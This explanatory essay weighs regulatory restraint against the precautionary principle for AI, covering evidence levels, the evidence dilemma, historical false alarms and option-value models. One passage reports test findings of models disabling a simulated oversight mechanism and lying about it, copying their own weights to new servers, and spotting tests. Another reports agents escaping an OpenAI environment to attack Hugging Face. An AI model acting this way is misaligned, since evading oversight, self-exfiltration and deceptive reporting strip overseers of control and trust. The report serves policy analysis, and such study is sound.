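# Should AI Regulation Wait for Realistic Harm? Restraint and Precaution Compared

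## The question and the terms it is argued in

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws and policies that control how companies build, sell and use AI systems. People have long disagreed about when to regulate. Some think governments should leave AI under existing law until someone can point to realistic harm, while others think some harms are too large or too hard to undo to wait for. Much of the vocabulary comes from environmental lawyers, who had much the same argument decades earlier.

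Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, argued on 3 May 2023 that governments should wait before regulating AI. He was speaking on the World Economic Forum's *Growth Hotspots* panel in Geneva. The Sociable's *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’* (2023) reports him as saying that governments clearly had to regulate AI, but should hold off until they saw "some meaningful harm that is actually happening". When the moderator, the CNN anchor Zain Asher, asked whether he meant waiting for harm before regulating, Schwarz said yes, because nobody could predict where the problems would be. He compared AI to cars, saying that governments introduced driving licences after dozens of people had died in accidents, and that it would have been a big mistake to require them when there were two cars on the road.

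Schwarz told the same panel that bad actors would use AI and that "it will cause real damage", a warning that Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) put in its headline. He had in mind spammers and people who manipulate elections. His test for a new rule had two steps. First, somebody must already have suffered at least a thousand dollars of damage. Second, the harm the rule would prevent must outweigh the good it would block. Taken literally, the first step is very easy to meet, since one successful scam is enough. Whether a rule passes therefore depends almost entirely on the second, which Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft’s chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be ‘used by bad actors’*, reported as a principle that the benefits of regulation to society should exceed the costs.

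Microsoft had not settled on Schwarz's position. Three weeks later, *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the company wanted rules for advanced models similar to the safeguards banks keep against fraud and terrorism. In July 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith was still looking for a middle position. He told Fortune (2026) that the US government lacked the tools it needed, and that it should avoid being heavy-handed while staying involved enough to act.

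### Restraint and precaution

Regulatory restraint is the policy of leaving a technology under existing law until there is evidence of realistic harm. It concerns what lawmakers should do, and the reason for holding back ends once that evidence arrives. Permissionless innovation is a closely related idea about what inventors may do. By default, people may use new technology without prior approval, and society deals with problems as they appear. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who defends this idea in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), treats it as a presumption with exceptions, such as autonomous weapons. Supporters of either idea can therefore favour strict rules for particular things, but they expect whoever wants a rule to provide the evidence for it.

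The precautionary principle shifts that burden, and how far depends on the version. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection. The standard wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures. The wording is fairly modest, since it covers only serious or irreversible damage, takes cost into account, and removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. A government could carefully study an uncertain risk, conclude that every available rule cost too much, and still comply.

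In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires developers to show that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. Medicines regulators in most countries already work this way, requiring a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The usual source for the strong form is a statement from a 1998 conference at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin. The participants wrote that when an activity threatens the environment or human health, precautionary measures should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They did not limit this to serious harm or mention cost. They placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, not the public, but did not demand a ban on everything unproven.

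Thierer, a critic, describes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which demands that innovators prove their products will cause no theoretical harm. He also quotes a milder summary by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says all versions share the idea that regulators should guard against potential harms even when the causal chain is unclear. The difference causes a lot of confusion. Someone can consistently accept the Rio wording while opposing a rule that every chatbot developer must prove safety in advance or obtain a licence.

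### Kinds of rule, and two ways of being wrong

Ex ante rules, usually licences, compulsory tests or bans, apply before a product causes harm. Ex post rules apply afterwards, and Thierer's Technology Liberation Front essay lists the main ones: lawsuits for injury or breach of contract, product recalls, and consumer protection law. Whether a rule is ex ante depends on when it applies, not on when lawmakers write it. Governments adopted the driving licence, Schwarz's own example, after people had died, but it has been an ex ante rule for every driver since, because the test comes before the first solo drive. So someone can want lawmakers to wait until harm occurs and then write an ex ante rule.

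A process rule requires companies to disclose, test or report, for example by publishing a safety plan or telling a regulator about serious incidents. Like a licence requirement, it applies before harm occurs, but it does not restrict what companies may build or sell. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit, surveys research on advanced AI. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several jurisdictions now have transparency and incident-reporting frameworks, but they think it is too early to tell how useful these are.

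A process rule can be hard to distinguish from a restriction. A duty to test works something like a licence requirement if a bad result or a missing signature keeps the model from reaching customers. By 2026, the US government had set up a voluntary review of new models before release. Fortune reported that critics that year thought US policy looked like licensing without a statute or clear rules.

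Regulators can make two errors. They can restrict something safe (a false alarm, or false positive) or allow something harmful (a missed harm, or false negative). In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues describe the first error slightly more broadly, as "ineffective or unnecessary regulations". The word "ineffective" is useful because a badly aimed rule can make both errors at once, burdening safe products while failing to stop the dangerous one. It is also hard to tell from the outcome which error, if any, a regulator made, because no disaster happens after a false alarm or after a rule that successfully prevents one.

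### What counts as realistic harm

People who say that regulation should wait for realistic harm may want any of four levels of evidence: a convincing account of how the harm would come about, a laboratory test, a close call or a list of victims.

The lowest is conjecture, an argument or model about something nobody has observed. The clearest AI example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe such scenarios as hypothesised. Some experts they cite find them implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible.

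The next level is measured capability, where testers have found that a system can do something dangerous or have been unable to rule it out. The second finding is much weaker than the first. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The most direct way to strengthen such a finding is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. The comparison group might have ordinary internet access. The difference between the groups helps show marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. A model that only repeats information found in any library adds little marginal risk, even if its output is alarming.

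The answer depends on the baseline, though. Bengio and colleagues include existing AI models in the baseline for a new one, and warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each of ten successive models raises some risk by 5 per cent over the model before it, the risk after the tenth is about 63 per cent higher than at the start.

An incident or near miss is an event outside the laboratory in which something went wrong, whether or not it did lasting damage. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, escaped from an internal environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, also reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, and that members of Congress demanded urgent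 action to find out what had happened. An event like this proves that such a thing can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it will happen or how bad the next one might be.

Realised harm is harm that has already happened to someone. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that these harms occur, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. So even with realised harm, we may know of cases without knowing how many there are.

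The scale ranks harms by the strength of the evidence, not by severity, so a conjecture about the end of humanity ranks below a realised thousand-dollar fraud. Most disputes over AI rules are about which level of evidence should trigger which measure. Schwarz wanted no new rules until harm had been realised. The US government acted at the level of measured capability when it asked OpenAI to limit a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners while capability assessments continued (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Many people are precautionary about some measures and restrained about others. For example, someone might support a duty to report incidents on the strength of a conjecture, compulsory safeguards once tests show a dangerous capability, and a ban only after people have been hurt.

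Two kinds of model make the choice of trigger more pressing. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and new dangerous capabilities tend to appear in these models first. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, because its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, are public. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a capability that testers find in a closed frontier model will appear within about a year in a model that nobody can withdraw, while major legislation, by their account, typically takes years.

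### The evidence dilemma

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions" or doing outright damage, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report, which Bengio chairs, draws on more than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations.

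The slowness has several causes. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output. Tests before release are poor predictors of what happens in use, a problem the report calls the evaluation gap. Developers also have commercial reasons, some legitimate, to withhold what they know about their training data and internal test results. More research would help with the first two problems, but it would not by itself make companies disclose what they know. Bengio and colleagues expect market pressures and poor coordination between institutions to remain obstacles even when the evidence is available.

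A second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has since taken up the problem. Its *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published in July 2026, warns that governments need evidence to regulate well, but may have lost the chance to act once that evidence is clear. UN India's *AI explained*, a summary for general readers, makes a slightly different point, that the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exists. In that case, lawmakers would have good evidence about systems that people no longer use, which could produce a false alarm as easily as a missed harm.

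By the 2026 edition, some risks had moved from theory to observation. Bengio and colleagues find that the evidence is now robust for AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, where criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio cited the use of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

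Bengio also said there that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. Most of that evidence comes from tests. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model was led to treat certain code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes every other measurement less trustworthy because a model may behave well only during tests.

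These findings move parts of the loss-of-control worry from conjecture to measured capability on the four-level scale, and no further. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. Their evidence came from before December 2025, more than half a year before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

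## The arguments for waiting and for acting early

Few people in this debate deny that regulators can act too early or too late. They disagree about which error is easier to notice and correct, and most of the arguments on either side address that question.

### Arguments for waiting

The most familiar argument for waiting is that lawmakers who write rules for a young technology have to guess how it will develop and what will go wrong. They often guess badly, and the rules tend to stay in force anyway, so a country that regulates early will probably have to live with rules based on mistakes. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), prof serious, a chartered engineer who works on complex software, argued that engineers design around a rule once it exists. Repealing the rule may be far easier than undoing those designs, so the damage can outlast it. The essay accepts safety codes and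 objects only to rules based on conjecture about what a technology might do.

Lawmakers and officials have sometimes guessed wrong about new technologies. In 1992 the US Congress tried to get ahead of home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act, but Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give an older example in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that people would die from lack of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels, which did explode. Bad rules may also last a long time. Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front cites a 2017 survey by Deloitte consultants, who found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never changed and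 another 17 per cent had changed only once. Some of those rules, however, may have needed no changes.

Early rules may also suit the companies already in the market, because those companies are visible and well organised, while the people who would gain from a product that nobody has built yet are not. On AI, prof serious asks only whether this might happen and gives no example of it happening.

In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between wrong-headed rules and dangerous delay a fallacy, because it assumes that governments cannot revise their rules. They admit that agreement on rules is hard to win and that institutions prefer stability to revision. Winter and Bullock suggest letting an agency define the terms that will quickly become outdated, because it can act faster than a legislature. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed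 in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underneath its best reasoning system. Legislators had probably added the threshold to reassure small companies and avoid favouring incumbents, but its assumption about training costs would have been outdated almost immediately.

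Restrictions can also prevent the experience that would show whether they were necessary. People learn what is wrong with a technology mostly by testing and using it, so a rule that stops them also preserves the uncertainty that justified it. This circularity is the most distinctive part of prof serious's case. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer makes a similar point about the learning curve, by which companies improve products through their mistakes. He cites J. Storrs Hall's view that regulation wrecked the learning curve for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

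Instead, prof serious proposes an observatory. Its staff would have access to data on how people use AI, receive reports of incidents and near misses, and hear from anyone with a problem to report. They could go directly to bodies with the power to demand changes to a system or restrict a use. Test results or near misses could trigger action before anyone suffered harm. On the four-level scale, this version of waiting ends at measured capability or a near miss, well before the realised harm that Schwarz wanted to wait for.

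Relying on experience works only when mistakes are small enough to survive and show up soon enough to correct. The observatory would also need companies to hand over their data and report their near misses. If they refused, somebody would have to compel them, which would be a process rule that applies before harm. A duty to test also produces experience, so the circularity is a serious objection to bans and licences but hardly applies to testing and disclosure.

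Delaying a useful product can also harm people, but this harm is harder to see. People injured by a dangerous product can complain, sue and appear in the news, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one usually never find out. Governments therefore overlook the harm from delay and restrict too much. In Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, Thierer and a co-author gave the example of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers. They estimated that up to 15,000 people died because the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve it in the 1980s.

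Misoprostol is a persuasive example because the drug existed and people could later work out what it would have done. Nobody can make that calculation for an AI system that does not exist yet. Its benefits are as conjectural as its harms, and someone who demands proof of the harms while taking the benefits on trust is not being neutral. People saved by a rule do not know it either. Thierer accepts the strictest controls where the possible harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. Because the list uses "or", an unlikely catastrophe could arguably qualify, although Thierer clearly thinks that most AI products would not.

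Some of the most feared AI harms have never happened, so it is hard to say how likely they are. An insurer can price fire cover because houses burn down every year, but there are no past cases of AI escaping human control against which to check an expert's estimate. A government that restricts people based on such an estimate is acting on a guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made this argument. It fits their broader view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species.

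Risk managers rarely have good probabilities, the philosopher Huw Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). They work with rough and contested numbers because doing nothing is also a choice. The worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Precision hardly matters by Price's standard, because that estimate could be a thousand times too high and still be 500 times over the limit.

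However, the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and it is unclear whether the equivalent for AI would be a year, a new model, or the whole enterprise. Price has also shown only that the risk deserves attention. To justify a particular rule, someone would still have to estimate how much it lowers the risk, and the lack of past cases makes that just as difficult.

Sunstein objects to strong precaution on logical grounds. If nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm, and both regulating and not regulating might cause it, the principle forbids both and gives no guidance. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, describe a case that seems to fit. Manufacturers cure bacon with nitrites, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens in the body. Banning nitrites puts lives at risk, and so does leaving them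 unregulated. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite, together with an additive that stops these carcinogens from forming. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. Sunstein's objection therefore holds only if there are just two options. It also doesn't apply to the weak form of the principle, since the Rio wording takes cost into account.

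### Arguments for acting early

Ordinary losses average out, as when a company loses money on one product and makes it back on the next. Ruin is a loss that nobody recovers from. In 2014 the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and several colleagues argued that societies should therefore refuse even a small risk of ruin, rather than weigh it against the benefits in the usual way. Small risks of ruin also build up with repetition. Someone who takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin a thousand times has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it.

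Winter and Bullock accept that this kind of argument is sound in theory but doubt that it settles much about AI. They argue that if democracies held back their research, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue theirs, so the total risk might not fall. AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. This second point is harder to answer, because if a country faces some chance of ruin whether or not it builds powerful AI, it cannot use the rule against ruin to decide and must still compare probabilities.

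Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster outweighs everything else, anybody can block anything by imagining one. Price replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for anyone who trusts those probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not. Both disputes therefore depend on how much weight an expert's guess deserves.

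David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time the problems are plain, businesses and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. If control only gets harder with time, governments should act early.

The Collingridge dilemma is that governments can control a technology most easily when they know least about it. That lack of knowledge is the argument for waiting, because early rules can become as hard to undo as the technology itself. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to change later, rather than regulating everything at once. This is hard to do with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

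A short record without disasters is a poor reason to wait to regulate a technology, because when disasters are rare, a short run of successes is likely whether or not the risk is tolerable. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing anyone. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 launches, but Price recounts that the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Even at the engineers' figure, the chance of completing 24 missions safely was 79 per cent, so the clean record was almost no help in deciding between two figures a thousand times apart. A long record would have been much more useful, because at the engineers' figure the chance of 500 safe launches in a row is below 1 per cent.

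Defenders of waiting can accept all this and still argue that *Challenger* better supports listening to test results than regulating before there are any. The engineers who warned against the launch had designed the system that failed. They had data on the danger from the cold, and one of them had predicted a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. prof serious would presumably act on such evidence too, having endorsed the prevention of failures "for which there is a credible technical basis". Price concedes that the question of expertise was unusually clear-cut in this case.

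Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser add that not acting is also a decision. While a government waits, companies keep building AI and people come to rely on it. In The Regulatory Review, they compare this to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. If waiting shapes society as much as regulating does, people who want to wait should justify it, just as regulators should justify their rules.

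That seems right, but it only removes the presumption in favour of waiting, without creating one in favour of regulating. Existing laws can also apply to AI in a country that has no AI law. Thierer and a co-author pointed out in Communications of the ACM that US agencies already oversaw AI in medicine, automated trading and vehicles under their existing powers, and that people could sue over faulty products. How much this helps depends on whether existing law covers the harm in question.

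### Does alarm distract people from present harms?

Critics of early action often also argue that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Some people who want effective regulation agree. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

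The complaint assumes that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and that those effects get in the way of dealing with present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) casts doubt on both premises. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it is not obvious why investment would stop anyone from dealing with current harms. The paper allows that some distraction is possible if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down what is happening now.

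Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm or, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each harm would be.

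The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the complaint were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group, with significance adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
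|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the complaint, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

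This is decent evidence that frightening headlines do not make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers as serious without having to choose between them, but a legislature has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. Reading five headlines is also very different from following several years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

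Alarm about extinction may not be very effective at mobilising the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern more than those about extinction. They also say that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

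### What the historical record can show

Both sides appeal to history, and Hansen and Tickner tried to count past regulatory false alarms. They searched the literature on health and the environment, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They accepted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there.

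Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra corn in case a blight returned, and it did not. In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required labels on saccharin, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer. In the fourth case, the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant for years to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, or critics had looked at only one of several risks.

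Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their data don't support so strong a claim. Most of their 88 cases came from a few sources, largely books by critics of regulation. The four cases that met a strict standard for false alarms therefore show roughly how often those critics were right. Measuring how often precautionary rules are false alarms would require a count of the rules. Critics also tend to pick famous cases, so their lists miss products that rules ended without public attention. About a third of the cases remain unsettled, and if all of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

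The comparison with missed harms is also skewed because the agency's reports mostly collected missed harms. For the first volume, the editors invited industry to submit false alarms but found none suitable. In addition, only saccharin and irradiation resemble the mistake that AI companies fear, because planting corn and vaccinating people are not restrictions on a technology.

Even a single case can be hard to classify. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives through air pollution. Hansen and Tickner do not count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because US utilities were already cutting back on nuclear projects for financial reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities had deferred 122 of 191 projects and cancelled nine.

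Japan provides a better measure of the harm from giving up nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, all its nuclear plants shut down and utilities turned to fossil fuels. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 per cent of the population. In a short version published by the Cato Institute under the same title, they put the accident's own toll at 1,362 deaths, with a projected 130 from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. The price rises therefore appear deadlier than the accident only if the 21-city estimate is extended to the whole country, which would give roughly 4,600 deaths.

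The extrapolation is reasonable, but the comparison is odd because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The price rises should be weighed against the deaths that a future accident would have caused, and nobody knows that number. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so its deaths arguably count as harm from precaution, which would make caution look much worse. This is also a single case, chosen because it was dramatic, so it cannot show how much harm precaution usually does. Famous missed harms have the same limitation as evidence about waiting. Japan closed its reactors in response to a disaster rather than conjecture, so the case is also a warning to people who want to wait for harm, because governments may overreact when it comes.

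### Resilience and optionality

Some writers try to find measures that help whether the mistake would be waiting or acting early. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want to make resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central to how society manages AI risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think controlling who has them or training them to behave well will be enough. For instance, a hospital with working backups suffers less from a cyberattack, regardless of who launches it or whether anyone predicted it. People can therefore agree to fund the backups even if they completely disagree about how likely an attack is.

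oliviahelens, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI might change what it means to be human more than any previous technology, which is hard to square with calling it normal. That has less force against the 2026 version, in which Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. A more basic limit is that resilience helps only if somebody is left to recover, so it does not answer the argument from ruin. It is also still a research agenda, and they have yet to show how much harm it would prevent.

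Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate now and put off most restrictions until the need is clear. They think AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what dangers and benefits it would bring, but its military uses mean it will need some government oversight. Competent institutions take years to build, so starting when the danger is obvious would be too late. They recommend reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security at AI companies and better pay for government experts. The burden on companies can be very light. For example, they say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

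The burden on taxpayers could be much heavier. They think governments should spend almost unlimited money on this, since even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. That seems inconsistent with their answer to the argument from ruin, where they doubted that a small chance of something enormous could settle policy. They can reply that public spending, unlike a ban, does not hold back innovation, but the money could be spent on other things.

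They also consider the objection that regulators who are given a power will start to see reasons to use it. They answer that elected politicians should oversee the regulators, and that most of the proposals gather information and give nobody new power to restrict AI. They left out wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them, so a well-informed government might still lack the power to act quickly.

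Speed was also the difficulty in the swine flu case. In 1976 one member of the US vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few members discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, because people could fall ill and die while the vaccine was on its way. Storing it would have been the better choice, since the pandemic never came and the vaccination programme led to some deaths. But the worry was reasonable, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Delay could matter even more with an open-weight model, because people can download it on the day it is released.

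## Modelling the costs of acting too early and too late

Economists have tried to work out when a government should hold back a risky technology and when to allow it. A made-up example shows the main idea behind their answer. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but has an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause a loss of 200. Benefits in the second period count as much as those in the first, and the government picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

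If the government allows the technology now, it gains 20 and faces an expected loss of 8 per cent of 200, or 16. Allowing it is therefore worth 4.

Now suppose that laboratory tests can establish during the first period whether the technology is dangerous. A government that holds it back gives up the first period's gain of 10, but in the second period it releases the technology only if it is safe. That gives a 92 per cent chance of gaining 10, so holding back is worth 9.2.

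If the danger shows up only when the technology is used, a government that waits learns nothing. In the second period it would face a gain of 10 against the same expected loss of 16, so it would refuse again and end up with 0. It would have done better to allow the technology at the start.

Finally, suppose that people can stop the harm after the first period, which limits the total loss to 20 instead of 200. Allowing the technology now brings 10 in the first period, a 92 per cent chance of another 10 in the second, and an 8 per cent chance of losing 20. The expected value is 10 + 9.2 − 1.6 = 17.6, which is higher than the value of waiting, even for a perfect test.

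| Situation | Allow now | Hold back one period |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm, tests reveal it | 4 | 9.2 |
| Irreversible harm, only use reveals it | 4 | 0 |
| Harm stoppable after one period for 20 | 17.6 | 9.2 at most |

The benefits and the 8 per cent chance are the same in every row. The best policy depends on whether people can undo the harm and whether anyone can find out about it without releasing the technology.

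These conclusions hold under some changes to the numbers. The cost of stopping the harm could rise to 125 before a perfect test became the better choice. Waiting is also still better if tests pass every safe technology but miss some dangerous ones, as long as they catch about two-thirds of the dangerous ones. That condition may be hard to meet for AI, since Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release are poor predictors of what happens in use.

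### Option value and sunk costs

When tests can reveal the danger, the chance to wait and learn has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the best decision available without waiting. Here that is 9.2 − 4 = 5.2. If nobody can learn anything by waiting, it is zero.

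*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the choice between developing wilderness land and preserving it. If developers build on a wilderness today, nobody can restore it even if people later come to value it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build later. A planner who compares only today's average benefits misses this difference and builds too readily.

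Irreversible actions can still be worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original argument against a critic and stressed that irreversibility only lowers the benefits of building, which the planner must still compare with the costs. In the worked example, if the chance of danger were 5 per cent instead of 8, allowing the technology now would be worth 10 and waiting for the test 9.5. Above 10 per cent, even a government that ignores option value should refuse to allow the technology untested. Option value therefore changes the decision only when the chance of danger is between about 5.3 and 10 per cent.

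Real cases may be similar. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified keeping more forest. But option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth, such as how to value its benefits to the rest of the world.

The same reasoning can favour waiting to regulate. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting early. But power companies also can't recover the money they spend on equipment to clean their emissions, even if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless. Such sunk costs are a reason to learn more before imposing a rule.

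The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To them, the chance to spend another year learning about the improvements was worth more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvements themselves. The economist Charles Sims writes that in environmental policy, sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage.

Pindyck calls the two effects a "bad news principle" and a "good news principle". The first concerns permanent damage, which may turn out worse than expected and which tightening the rules later will not repair. The second concerns the permanent costs of a rule, which are wasted if the harm turns out milder than expected. In the worked example, it would be better to allow the technology now if holding it back required a testing regime with an unrecoverable cost of more than 5.2.

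For AI, the sunk costs of a rule would include the systems that engineers design around it, which might outlast the rule. These costs depend heavily on the kind of rule. A company that has to report serious incidents can stop reporting the day the duty ends and will have lost little, so the good news principle is a weak argument against reporting duties. It is a stronger argument against a licensing system that decides which companies enter the market.

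In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich accept that the wish to keep options open is a reason for a society about to learn a lot to be especially careful in the meantime. But they consider it a weak economic basis for a general rule because other effects can outweigh it. For example, people who expect good information later also know that they will be able to adapt to it, which makes the future safer and gives them less reason to hold back today.

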